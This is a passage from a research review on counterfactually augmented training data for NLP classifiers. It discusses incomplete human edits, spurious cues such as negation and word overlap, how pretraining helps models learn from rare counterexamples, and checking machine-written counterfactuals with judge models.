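Human editors also seem to find something that an automatic method misses. When the researchers instead replaced the words a neural network attended to most, the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell only to 75.9%. Replacing all the other words lowered it slightly further, to 74.4%.

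BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing the edited passages with random words hurt its accuracy more than replacing the rest, as expected, but replacing the rest still lowered accuracy by 13.6 to 17.7 points on the outside sources. BERT may have been getting useful information from the unedited words, or, because it processes each word in context, long runs of random words may have ruined the context for the passages that remained. Replacing only a tenth of the unedited words raised BERT's accuracy by 2.4 points on Amazon and 1.7 on Yelp, but lowered it by 1.8 on Twitter.

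For inference, the researchers used SNLI pairs in which annotators had marked the words that justified the label. Replacing the marked words lowered BERT's accuracy on one half of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, with only two possible labels. Replacing the unmarked words lowered it to 70.8%. The comparison is uneven, because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these had far more marked words than unmarked ones. Even so, replacing the words that supposedly don't matter again made BERT less accurate.

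### Edits that change only part of the meaning

If BERT does use the unedited words, CAD has a drawback that the regression model leaves out. That model has a single causal feature, which the editor changes completely. Editors of real sentences often change only some of the features that determine the label.

Joshi and He give the example of two children eating a pizza near a lady. An editor makes a true hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The number of children is the same in both versions, so it doesn't help predict the label within this pair. A model that learns from such pairs to rely only on the verb will miss the error when another hypothesis mentions three children.

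Qiu and colleagues show, for a simple classifier, that the usual training objective encourages this. The classifier scores a text as *w*ᵣ*x*ᵣ + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ, where *x*ᵣ is the revised features and *x*ₖ is those the editor kept. The second term is identical for the original and the edited text, so increasing it pushes both towards the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Only the weight on the revised features can separate the two, so training tends to raise *w*ᵣ and lower *w*ₖ.

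Joshi and He worked out when edited data do more harm than good. In their linear model, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature has an average that changes sign with the label. They call features robust if their relation to the label stays the same in new text, and the rest spurious. The sum of the squared averages for a set of features measures how well those features separate the labels. This sum is 1 for all the robust features together and 1 for all the spurious ones. The edited features contribute *p* of the robust total.

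A model trained on ordinary data gives equal weight to the robust and spurious features. A model trained on the incomplete edits gives weight only to the edited features, so it drops the spurious features and the unedited robust ones together. Joshi and He measured error as the mean squared difference from an ideal model that uses all the robust features and nothing else, on test data where the spurious features no longer predict the label. Their Proposition 1 states that CAD gives the larger error if

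*p* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767.

By this result, edits that cover less than about three quarters of the robust signal are worse than no edits at all.

The published threshold appears to be too high. The last step of the proof omits the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features. With that term restored, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − *p*)/(2(1 + *p*)), compared with 1/6 for ordinary training, and the threshold drops to one half. At *p* = 0.25 CAD's error is 0.30, nearly double the baseline, and at *p* = 0.8 it is 0.056, a third of the baseline. Edits still help if they cover enough of the robust features and hurt if they don't. The exact threshold means little for real text, since it depends on the robust and spurious features being equally strong.

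### What one kind of edit does to the others

To see whether this happens in practice, Joshi and He sorted the human edits to SNLI into six kinds and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time. Each training set had 700 seeds and their 700 edited versions, and the baseline had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The next table shows the results when all the training edits were insertions, such as adding "tall" before "man". The last column gives the same comparison averaged over five samples of training data.

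| Kind of edit in the test pairs | Ordinary pairs (%) | Insertions only (%) | Difference | Difference over five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 74.9 | 79.3 | +4.4 | +7.6 |
| Deletion | 65.8 | 69.8 | +4.0 | +5.2 |
| Replacing single words | 75.2 | 67.8 | −7.3 | −4.0 |
| Replacing phrases | 76.8 | 70.5 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| Changing a number or quantity | 74.4 | 66.3 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| Changing a negation | 69.3 | 55.0 | −14.3 | −9.0 |

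RoBERTa improved on insertions and on deletions, which are insertions in reverse, and did worse on everything else. Most of these drops become much smaller with repeated sampling, and the drop on quantities nearly disappears. The drop on negation remains large, though that test set has only 80 examples.

Training on other kinds of edit generalized better. Models trained on phrase replacements did slightly better than the baseline on word replacements and insertions, probably because replacing phrases covers many different changes of meaning. On BoolQ, the yes/no question dataset, training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on all the other kinds of edit, for example from 61.0% to 70.8% on changes of quantity. But those edits made up only 683 of 9,427 training examples, so the model could still learn whatever they left out from the ordinary questions.

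If incomplete coverage is the problem, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He started with insertions and added the other kinds of edit one at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose with variety and was above the baseline with all kinds included. But the full human-edited set is unevenly mixed. By their count, it has 2,760 examples of phrase replacement, 344 of changed quantities and 200 of changed negations. Collecting more edits of the same sort adds little variety, which may be why RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off as the augmented set grew.

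### Why a strong encoder has more to lose

A weak encoder trained on a few thousand ordinary pairs may never learn to use quantities or sentence structure, so edits that steer it away from these features do little harm. RoBERTa probably does learn to use them, partly because it learns better from rare examples, so the same edits can harm it more.

A formula from *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* makes the trade-off explicit. Take a classifier trained on ordinary text, and let *E*, *U* and *R* be the squared sizes of its weights on the edited features, the unedited robust features and the spurious features. The paper measures how close a classifier comes to the ideal one by the cosine of the angle between their weights, where 1 is a perfect match. The formulas simplify to

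ordinary text: √((*E* + *U*)/(*E* + *U* + *R*)), CAD: √(*E*/(*E* + *U*)).

Suppose a weak encoder has *E* = 4, *U* = 1 and *R* = 2. CAD then raises the match from 0.85 under ordinary training to 0.89. If a stronger encoder uses the unedited features more and the cue less, with *E* = 4, *U* = 2 and *R* = 1, CAD lowers the match from 0.93 to 0.82. The edits are equally good in both cases, but the stronger encoder has a better baseline and CAD discards more. This would explain a loss for RoBERTa on MNLI where BERT roughly broke even.

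The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than the algebra. Joshi and He tested separate kinds of edit only on RoBERTa, so their results don't show whether a weaker encoder would have lost less. *Unlock the Potential* gives five examples of errors by a RoBERTa model trained on edited film reviews. One is the line "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style", from a positive review. The model trained on original reviews was 99% confident that the line was positive, while the one trained on edited reviews narrowly predicted negative. The other examples also depend on negation, contrast or hypothetical phrasing, which editors seldom change. But five examples are few, and the researchers picked them to make this point.

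The same paper argues that inference suffers more than sentiment because more features can determine an inference pair's label, so editors leave more of them unchanged. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in composition. Half of the augmented film reviews and four fifths of the augmented inference pairs are edits, so the inference set has a much smaller share of unedited text to compensate for the features the edits miss.

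How much ordinary text accompanies the edits seems to matter. In the linear model, a suitable mixture of the ordinary and CAD-trained classifiers comes closer to the ideal than either does alone. Joshi and He tried something similar with RoBERTa, using 7,000 inference pairs, of which only a tenth were edits. When the edits were insertions, accuracy across all types of edited test pairs was 72.9%, compared with 71.4% after training on ordinary pairs alone. On changed negations, both scored 77.3%. The larger training set may also have helped, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the proportion. But it suggests that the harm comes from edits dominating a small training set, and that a strong encoder can tolerate a modest number of them.

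### When the edits strengthen a cue

Incomplete edits make a model neglect useful features, but edits can also do harm by changing a spurious cue along with the label. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) discusses this problem for programs that edit beer reviews. Suppose the label rates the smell, and the review praises both smell and taste. A program that should rewrite the praise for the smell as criticism might rewrite the praise for the taste instead. The new review then has a negative label for smell but still praises it, and its only negative words are about taste. Training on it strengthens the association between taste and the smell label, which CAD should break. Replacing the taste sentence with nonsense does less damage, because it adds noise without making taste a better predictor of the label.

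Human editors did something similar with negation. Joshi and He looked at the inference pairs whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't". Contradiction was already the most common label for these pairs among the seeds, and adding the edits made it even more common, probably because inserting "not" is an easy way to turn a true sentence into a false one.

They then tested RoBERTa on two sets where a negation word appears but the answer is not contradiction. On the stress test, which appends "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, accuracy was 57.5% after training on ordinary SNLI pairs and 49.6% after CAD. On ordinary MNLI pairs with a negation in the hypothesis, accuracy was 63.3% after ordinary training and 55.7% after CAD. With five runs per model, each gap is at least three times its standard error. The MNLI result is more convincing, since a model might fail the stress test only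 because the added phrase is odd. Huang and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues also found that CAD lowered accuracy on items with added negation, so this is one of the most consistent findings about the human-edited inference set.

The evidence on word overlap is less consistent. Joshi and He found that the edits made entailment even more common among pairs where over 90% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. On the half of HANS where the overlap shortcut fails, RoBERTa scored below 10% with or without CAD, but a model that almost always answers "entailment" there has little room to get worse. Qiu and colleagues found that CAD raised accuracy on a different set of overlap items.

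Negation is also harder to handle than a cue like "horror", because it is part of the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) contrasts it with the name of a film's director, which one can replace without changing the sentiment. A reader often needs the negation word to work out the label, although the word alone does not determine it. An editor therefore cannot always leave negation unchanged, which CAD assumes is possible for spurious cues.

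Balancing the labels would not make the word "not" irrelevant either. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points out that a feature can carry no information about the label on its own even though changing it changes the correct answer. If "not" were equally common under all three labels, a model could no longer guess the label from the word alone, but it would still need to work out what the "not" applied to. The revised premises are the human edits best suited to teaching this, because they keep the hypothesis fixed.

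## What pretraining already supplies: learning from rare counterexamples

The explanation of RoBERTa's losses assumed that it learns more than BERT from minority examples, the few ordinary texts in which the cue and the label disagree. Most of the evidence comes from Tu, Lalwani and colleagues' *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned five encoders on all 393,000 MNLI pairs and tested them on HANS, whose template-generated hypotheses use only words from the premise. One encoder had BERT's architecture but started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Each figure is an average of five runs.

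| Encoder | Pretraining text | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | none | 67.9 | 49.9 |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Without pretraining, the encoder did no better on HANS than a model that always answers "entailment". A larger model and more pretraining text each raised the score. The overlap shortcut gives the right answer on half of HANS, so that half can add at most 50 points to the total. RoBERTa-large must therefore have answered at least 54% of the other half correctly, and BERT-base at least 25%. This is a large improvement, but RoBERTa-large may still have missed nearly half of the items where the shortcut fails.

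*Think Twice* (2023) found a similar trend in question answering, where models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on the cues it measured. RoBERTa-large was among the exceptions.

Tu and colleagues attribute the HANS scores to counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. MNLI contains 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261 pairs that contradict the shortcut, so the two groups evidently used different criteria.) These 727 pairs are less than 0.2% of the training set, but a model can learn from them that word overlap does not guarantee entailment, which is what HANS tests. On this account, better pretraining lets a model learn more from these pairs.

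The results for the separate parts of HANS fit this account. About 85% of the 727 pairs match the broadest version of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT-base scored 75.8% on the part of HANS that tests this version, 59.1% on the part where the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, and 52.7% on the part where it is an unbroken stretch. The model did best on the pattern with the most minority examples, although the other two may also be harder to learn. Tu and colleagues add that RoBERTa's extra pretraining helps mainly with the broadest version, but their figures barely support this. RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by 12.7 points on that part and by 10.9 and 11.2 points on the other two.

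Minority examples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues measured 62.5% on HANS, compared with the 53.8% that McCoy and colleagues had reported for the same encoder, and attributed the difference to longer fine-tuning. A comparison will therefore underestimate what a model can learn from ordinary data if training ends once accuracy on ordinary test examples levels off.

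### Removing the minority examples

To test this account, Tu and colleagues removed minority examples from MNLI and fine-tuned the encoders again. They ranked the pairs not labelled entailment by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, then deleted increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest share. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of pairs at random.

Deleting training examples at random left accuracy on HANS unchanged. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model, and after 6.4% of the training set had been removed this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

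Tu and colleagues conclude that pretrained models generalize better from rare patterns but do not extrapolate to unseen ones. The deletions left pretraining unchanged, so if pretraining alone had taught the encoders to resist the overlap shortcut, they should have kept most of their accuracy on HANS. Their loss of accuracy is evidence against the common view that a model pretrained on enough varied text can handle sentence patterns absent from its fine-tuning data.

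The experiment has two limitations. First, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap, so the models must also have learned from pairs with partial overlap. Second, deleting these pairs makes the pattern rarer but also makes the cue more reliable. A model might distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors" and still answer by word overlap, because nothing in the remaining data penalizes it. The result shows that pretraining did not make the encoders prefer the right feature in this case, but they may still have been able to represent it.

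The paper's multi-task experiments, which train one encoder on several datasets at once, give sharper evidence from a smaller deletion. The main task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Deleting 228 minority examples from the 364,000 Quora pairs lowered BERT-base's accuracy on the matching challenge set from 45.9% to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. So a few hundred examples in a very large dataset can account for most of a measured improvement.

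### Why larger models gain little on PAWS

The benefit of pretraining almost disappears on that challenge set, PAWS. Two Quora questions that contain exactly the same words usually mean the same thing, a cue similar to the one in HANS. PAWS breaks this pattern by swapping words, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

After ordinary fine-tuning on the Quora pairs, BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, while the same encoder without pretraining scored 40.6%. BERT-large scored 40.1%, RoBERTa-base 42.6%, and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs for RoBERTa-large. None of the models came close to 50%.

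Minority examples are scarcer in the Quora data, where Tu and colleagues counted 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. The pattern also seems harder to learn. When the researchers fine-tuned encoders directly on 11,990 examples from either HANS or PAWS, all the encoders quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but improved slowly on PAWS and struggled to reach about 90% even with all the examples. HANS sentences come from a few templates and average 9.2 words, while PAWS sentences are more complex and average 20.7. Within PAWS, accuracy also fell as sentences became longer and their grammatical structure deeper.

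The number of minority examples a model needs depends on the pattern. A few hundred were enough for a pretrained encoder to make progress on HANS but not on PAWS.

### A prediction for edited texts

CAD adds minority examples, so Tu and colleagues' account suggests when it should help. A simple calculation makes the suggestion more precise.

Suppose *n* texts in an ordinary training set contain the cue, and in a share *p* of them the cue agrees with the label. The set then has *n*(1 − *p*) minority examples. An augmented set of the same size, with *n*/2 seeds containing the cue and *n*/2 edits that keep it, has *n*/2 minority examples whatever *p* is. If a model needs *T* minority examples to learn the right feature, CAD should have an advantage only when

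*n*(1 − *p*) < *T* ≤ *n*/2.

The table shows this for 1,000 texts containing the cue, with an easy pattern that takes 50 minority examples to learn and a harder one that takes 200.

| Share agreeing with the cue | Minority examples, ordinary | Minority examples, augmented | CAD helps if *T* = 50 | CAD helps if *T* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 500 | no | no |
| 90% | 100 | 500 | no | yes |
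| 99% | 10 | 500 | yes | yes |
| 100% | 0 | 500 | yes | yes |

Better pretraining should lower *T*. Edits should then be redundant where ordinary data contain a reasonable number of exceptions to the cue, and remain valuable where the cue is nearly perfect. Tu and colleagues did not test this prediction, since they did not train on counterfactual edits, but Joshi and He later used their account to explain RoBERTa's results with CAD. The fixed threshold is a simplification, because real models learn gradually. Human editors also do not always keep the cue, as Joshi and He showed with negation.

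Training set size matters as well as *p*. A random sample of 8,300 MNLI pairs, the size of the human-edited inference set, would contain only about 15 of the 727 minority examples. This may partly explain why Joshi and He's RoBERTa, trained on a few thousand SNLI pairs, scored below 10% on the half of HANS where the shortcut fails, while RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on all of MNLI must have scored at least 48%. The edits in Joshi and He's CAD did not supply the missing examples, because they strengthened the link between overlap and entailment.

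Tu and colleagues' multi-task results offer some indirect support for the prediction. Training on extra datasets raised BERT-base's score on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2% but did not help RoBERTa-base, whose score went from 74.1% to 72.8%. On PAWS, where neither encoder had learned much from ordinary data, BERT-base gained 9.8 points and RoBERTa-base gained 9.1. RoBERTa-base, the stronger encoder, gained much less than BERT-base only on HANS, where it had already learned the pattern from ordinary examples.

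### Augmentation that keeps the label

Pretraining may also supply the variety of wording that augmentation would otherwise add. In *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested two generic methods meant to preserve a sentence's meaning and label. One replaces words with synonyms and randomly inserts, deletes or swaps words. The other translates a sentence into German and back. They fine-tuned the base versions of three pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six datasets with between 500 and about 8,000 original examples.

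The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the better of the two methods. The figures for the LSTM, a small network without pretraining, come from earlier experiments on partly different datasets.

| Model | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +3.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +0.82 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.22 | −0.01 |
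| RoBERTa | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

RoBERTa gained nothing from augmentation, even though the experiment favoured augmentation in two ways. The augmented sets were larger than the originals, and the two augmentation methods together received twice as many tuning runs as training without them.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining on more text already gives models the practice with unusual words and sentence structures that these methods provide. To check, they looked at film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. A sample of 100 of these reviews contained 206 words found nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 in random samples of the same size.

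This is the same decline from simple models to BERT to RoBERTa that researchers report for CAD, but it doesn't show that CAD is also redundant. Paraphrasing a negative horror review produces another negative horror review, which adds variety but no minority example. Pretraining could therefore make paraphrases useless without reducing the need for label-changing edits. Longpre and colleagues conclude that augmentation for pretrained models should be more targeted. They found one exception, BERT on MNLI, where augmentation raised accuracy by more than 2% in relative terms. They speculate that the random changes may have spread cues such as "not" more evenly across the labels.

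### Varying the strength of the cue

A direct test of the prediction would vary the strength of a cue and compare CAD with a size-matched baseline at each level. Several experiments have varied cue strength by changing how often the cue and the label disagree during training, but they did not compare CAD with a baseline.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) examined what determines how many minority examples a model needs. Lovering, Jha and colleagues built 20 datasets of template sentences for models to judge as grammatical or not. In one, the right feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. They started with 2,000 sentences in which the cue always agreed with the label, then introduced minority examples at rates from 0.1% to 50%. For each dataset, they recorded the lowest rate at which a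 fine-tuned model became almost perfect.

They also measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from the pretrained model. The easier the right feature was to detect relative to the cue, the fewer minority examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. This may explain the difference between HANS and PAWS, since the structures in PAWS are probably harder to detect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that GPT-2 models trained with reinforcement learning also rely more on features that are easier to detect.

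Lovering and colleagues found that, for some datasets, the models needed no minority examples. When the right feature was easier to detect than the cue, the models used it even though the two had agreed in every training sentence. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that pretrained models do not extrapolate is therefore too general. Whether they extrapolate depends on whether pretraining has made the right feature easier to detect than the cue. If it has, then CAD would be redundant even when the cue perfectly predicts the training labels.

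At the other extreme, a balanced training set may not be enough. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, and the hardest of the features the network should have used was whether any number appeared twice in a row. With as many minority examples as examples containing both the cue and that feature, the network stopped relying on the cue but still did not use the feature properly. Adding only a few minority examples could also backfire, because when they made up less than about 1% of the data, the network often switched to another rule based on the same cue. In the calculation above, *T* can exceed *n*/2, and then CAD may remove reliance on the cue without improving accuracy much.

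#### A strong cue in current language models

The clearest recent evidence comes from larger models. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six generative, instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell whether a biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. The other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was an added sentence giving someone's opinion of the solution.

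In the main experiments, one value of the cue appeared in 95% of the training examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test set reversed these proportions. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower score means the ranking is mostly backwards. The table shows averages over the six models, and each range spans the results from two fine-tuning methods.

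| Training | Occupation | Maths grading |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.113 |
| Fine-tuning with a 95% cue | 0.271–0.378 | 0.062–0.077 |
| Fine-tuning with a balanced cue | 0.938–0.945 | 0.688–0.791 |

The occupation task is the better test, because the models graded maths largely by the stated opinion even before fine-tuning. On occupations, they ranked the biographies fairly well at first, but fine-tuning with the strong cue reversed the ranking. When fine-tuned on balanced data, the same models ranked the biographies almost perfectly. Modern pretraining and 5% minority examples did not stop the models from relying on gender.

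This looks inconsistent with Tu and colleagues' account, but a formula from Matton and colleagues helps to reconcile the two. They assume that fine-tuning teaches a model the true probabilities in its training data. The model's log-odds for label 1 are then

log-odds from the content + log[*P*(cue | label 1) / *P*(cue | label 0)].

With proportions of 95% and 5%, the second term is either +2.94 or −2.94, which multiplies the odds of the label the cue favors by 19. When the cue and the content disagree, the answer follows the cue unless the content alone makes the correct label more than 95% probable. If the cue agrees with the label only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to 60%.

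The formula depends on the share of minority examples, not their number, so more ordinary data with the same proportions would not remove the second term. A large supply of minority examples can therefore make CAD redundant only if the model reads the content with near certainty, which may be possible for the short template sentences in HANS but is harder for a biography or a maths solution. This strengthens the prediction that edits are valuable when the cue is nearly perfect, but the prediction that they are otherwise redundant holds only when the model has little doubt about the content.

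The reversed test set is an extreme case, and balanced data are only a stand-in for CAD. Balancing weakened the cue without editing any biographies, whereas CAD would rewrite them, for example to turn an attorney into a paralegal. The scores show how much successful edits could help, but actual edits by people or machines might help less.

#### Mixed results in post-training

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared training sets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on question answering, maths and instructions with constraints, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning and two methods that also learn from rejected answers.

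The higher contamination rate often did no harm. In one maths set, the correct solutions contained particular common words that the rejected ones lacked. After supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy was 55.1% with 10% contamination and 56.7% with 90%. This is weak evidence that the models ignored the cue, because a solution can include an unnecessary word and still be correct. The largest drop, from 46.5% to 10.8%, is not very informative either. It came from question-answering data in which the preferred response was always "no answer", so the training mostly taught the models not to answer.

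In a third case, which is closer to the prediction, the correct answers came only from the last 70% of the passage. This pattern can mislead a model when the answer is near the beginning. Raising contamination from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy after supervised fine-tuning from 43.9% to 32.0%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 10.8 points and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 12.3. Shuieh and colleagues call the effect of size inconclusive. With only one run per setting, a difference of 1.5 points is no evidence that the larger model resists the cue better.

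A stronger cue usually does more harm, but not always. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks. One-layer networks followed the shortcut once it agreed with the label in at least 70% of the training examples, and scored between 1% and 20% on examples where the shortcut failed. Two-layer networks instead learned the general rule more often as the imbalance grew. On a task with three labels, one two-layer design reached a generalization rate of 90% when the shortcut agreed with the label half the time, and 0% when it agreed a third of the time and so carried no information. These networks had no pretraining, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning, but it shows that balancing a cue doesn't always make the right feature easier to learn.

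## Tests with machine-written counterfactuals and larger models

The human-edited set is small because the researchers had to pay people for every edit. Later researchers used language models to write the edits for almost nothing. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) put the cost of rewriting IMDb with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at about $2, although their estimate of $0.0005 per text implies $12.50 for 25,000 reviews. At the rate Kaushik and colleagues paid, $12.50 would have bought only 19 human revisions.

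Early methods for writing counterfactuals by machine used GPT-3. CORE (2022) combined it with a search system, and DISCO (2023) used it to produce many edited inference examples. CATfOOD (2024), which Jin and colleagues cite as an early use of large language models to write counterfactuals, aimed to improve accuracy on text from other sources.

The procedure usually has four steps, each of which can go wrong. Researchers choose the texts to edit, prompt a language model (the writer) to rewrite each one so that a different label fits, check that the label changed, and train a second model (the learner) on the originals and edits together.

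### Choosing and rewriting the texts

The simplest choice is to edit every training text. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, instead looked for the cues first, by scoring every two-word phrase *w* in SNLI's hypotheses against every label *l*:

score = log(number of times *w* occurs with *l*) × log[*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)].

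The score is high for phrases that are both common and strongly tied to one label. The top phrase for contradiction was "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always with that label. The model gpt-5-mini then edited pairs containing the top phrases. It changed only the premise, so the phrase stayed in place while the label changed.

Jin and colleagues look for spurious cues without counting phrases. They train five classifiers and find the five words in each text that most influence each classifier. If most of the classifiers agree on a word, the method assumes that it determines the label. The other influential words count as spurious, and the writer must keep them. The method will therefore mistake a spurious cue for a word that determines the label if most of the classifiers rely on it. If all five relied on "nobody", for example, the method would change that word along with the label,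 although CAD requires keeping it. Researchers can add known cues to the spurious list by hand, but then they have to know the cues beforehand, which the method otherwise avoids.

Rewriting with a language model can introduce unnecessary changes. In *SALAD*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for small edits and showed one beside a human edit of the same review. The original review says "Long, boring, blasphemous", and the reviewer was glad to see the ending credits. The human editor wrote "Long, fascinating, soulful" and made the reviewer sad to see them. GPT-4o-mini wrote "Short, exciting, delightful", followed by "Always have I been so happy to see the beginning credits roll." It reversed nearly every word that has an opposite, including "long" and "ending", which did not need to change.

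The prompt affects how much a language model changes the original text. When Bae and colleagues asked only for a negative sentence, the edits shared 55% of their words with the originals. A prompt that named the task, asked for few changes and listed the kinds of words to change raised this to 87%, compared with 93% for human edits. *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023) also found that detailed guidelines were critical for GPT-3.5. The examples in the prompt mattered less, since the model could produce reasonable edits even when given an unreasonable example.

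Jin and colleagues rewrite whole texts instead of making small edits. Their system breaks a text into short statements, each with a subject, predicate and object. It then changes the statements containing words that determine the label, shuffles some of the others and turns the list back into prose. In one example, the new review has a positive label but still complains that "the timeline is screwed up" and that the villain has no motivation. Jin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such a text lies close to the boundary between the labels. But these complaints are real reasons for a negative review, so by Joshi and He's argument about incomplete edits, a model trained on many such texts may learn to disregard criticism of the plot.

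### Checking that the label changed

Researchers have studied the third step most closely. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used two prompting methods to have five language models edit texts from three datasets: news articles to sort by topic, film-review extracts from SST-2, and SNLI pairs. Fifteen judge models, including the five that wrote the edits, labelled the edited texts. Ninety people also labelled a sample of 45 edits for each editing model, method and dataset. An edit counted as successful if its label differed from the original's, even if it was not the target label.

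According to the participants' labels, 62% to 87% of the news edits succeeded, depending on the writer and method, but only 42% to 73% of the sentiment edits did. The judges did not reliably detect the failures. Even the best judges' success rates differed from the participants' by an average of 22.8 percentage points. They usually overestimated success on the sentiment edits. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, judging its own edits from one method, counted 86% as successful, while the participants counted 62%.

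One news edit shows why the task is difficult. The original reports that the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson ended his team's losing streak. To turn this into business news, Llama3-70B wrote that he struck out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters" and that the losing streak was in the stock market. The result fits neither sports nor business well. A judge model that reasoned step by step first identified the pitcher and the sports context, then labeled it business.

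A judge's accuracy on the task was a poor guide to its reliability. BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on the news dataset labelled about 95% of ordinary articles correctly, more than any of the larger models, but fine-tuned judges were the least likely to agree with people about the edits. The most reliable judges were not fine-tuned on the dataset and came from a different model family than the model that wrote the edits. Using a model to check its own edits is therefore convenient but risky.

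The human labels are also questionable. Participants judged every sampled SNLI edit successful, for all five writers and both methods, although agreement between participants was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the participants. The instructions may have influenced them too, because they were told the texts were "explanations" from which to simulate a model's behaviour. Some of the 22.8-point gap may therefore come from the participants' errors. The sentiment result is easier to believe, since judging whether a short review is positive needs little instruction.

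Bae and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's edits with their intended labels, without checking them. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the accuracy of their rewriting in detail. Román Jaimes kept an edit only if both gpt-5-mini and Google's gemini-2.5-flash approved it, and then checked the validation set by hand. But gpt-5-mini had written the edits it was judging, and the judges had to assume that anything the premise did not mention was absent from the scene. Under that rule, a hypothesis that mentions an extra person counts as a contradiction, though SNLI's writers might have labelled it neutral.

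Wang and colleagues also tested whether using a larger model to write the edits helps. They trained BERT on 500 original texts from each dataset and then on the same texts plus their edits, with labels from the judges. The table shows, in percentages, the human success rates for the method that supplied these edits and BERT's average accuracy on ordinary test data across the seven judges used for each writing model.

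| Writer | News edits that succeeded | Sentiment edits that succeeded | BERT, news | BERT, sentiment | BERT, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 76.6 | 77.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 80.0 | 62.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 84.4 | 57.8 | 83.9 | 81.6 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 62.2 | 66.7 | 82.4 | 83.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama3, 8 billion | 75.6 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 62.1 |
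| Llama3, 70 billion | 64.4 | 42.2 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 62.9 |

Larger writers did not consistently produce more successful edits or a better learner. With 45 edits per cell, each success rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so most differences between writers could be due to chance. The gains over training without edits are larger, but they may come from the extra data, since the augmented sets had 1,000 texts and the baseline had 500.

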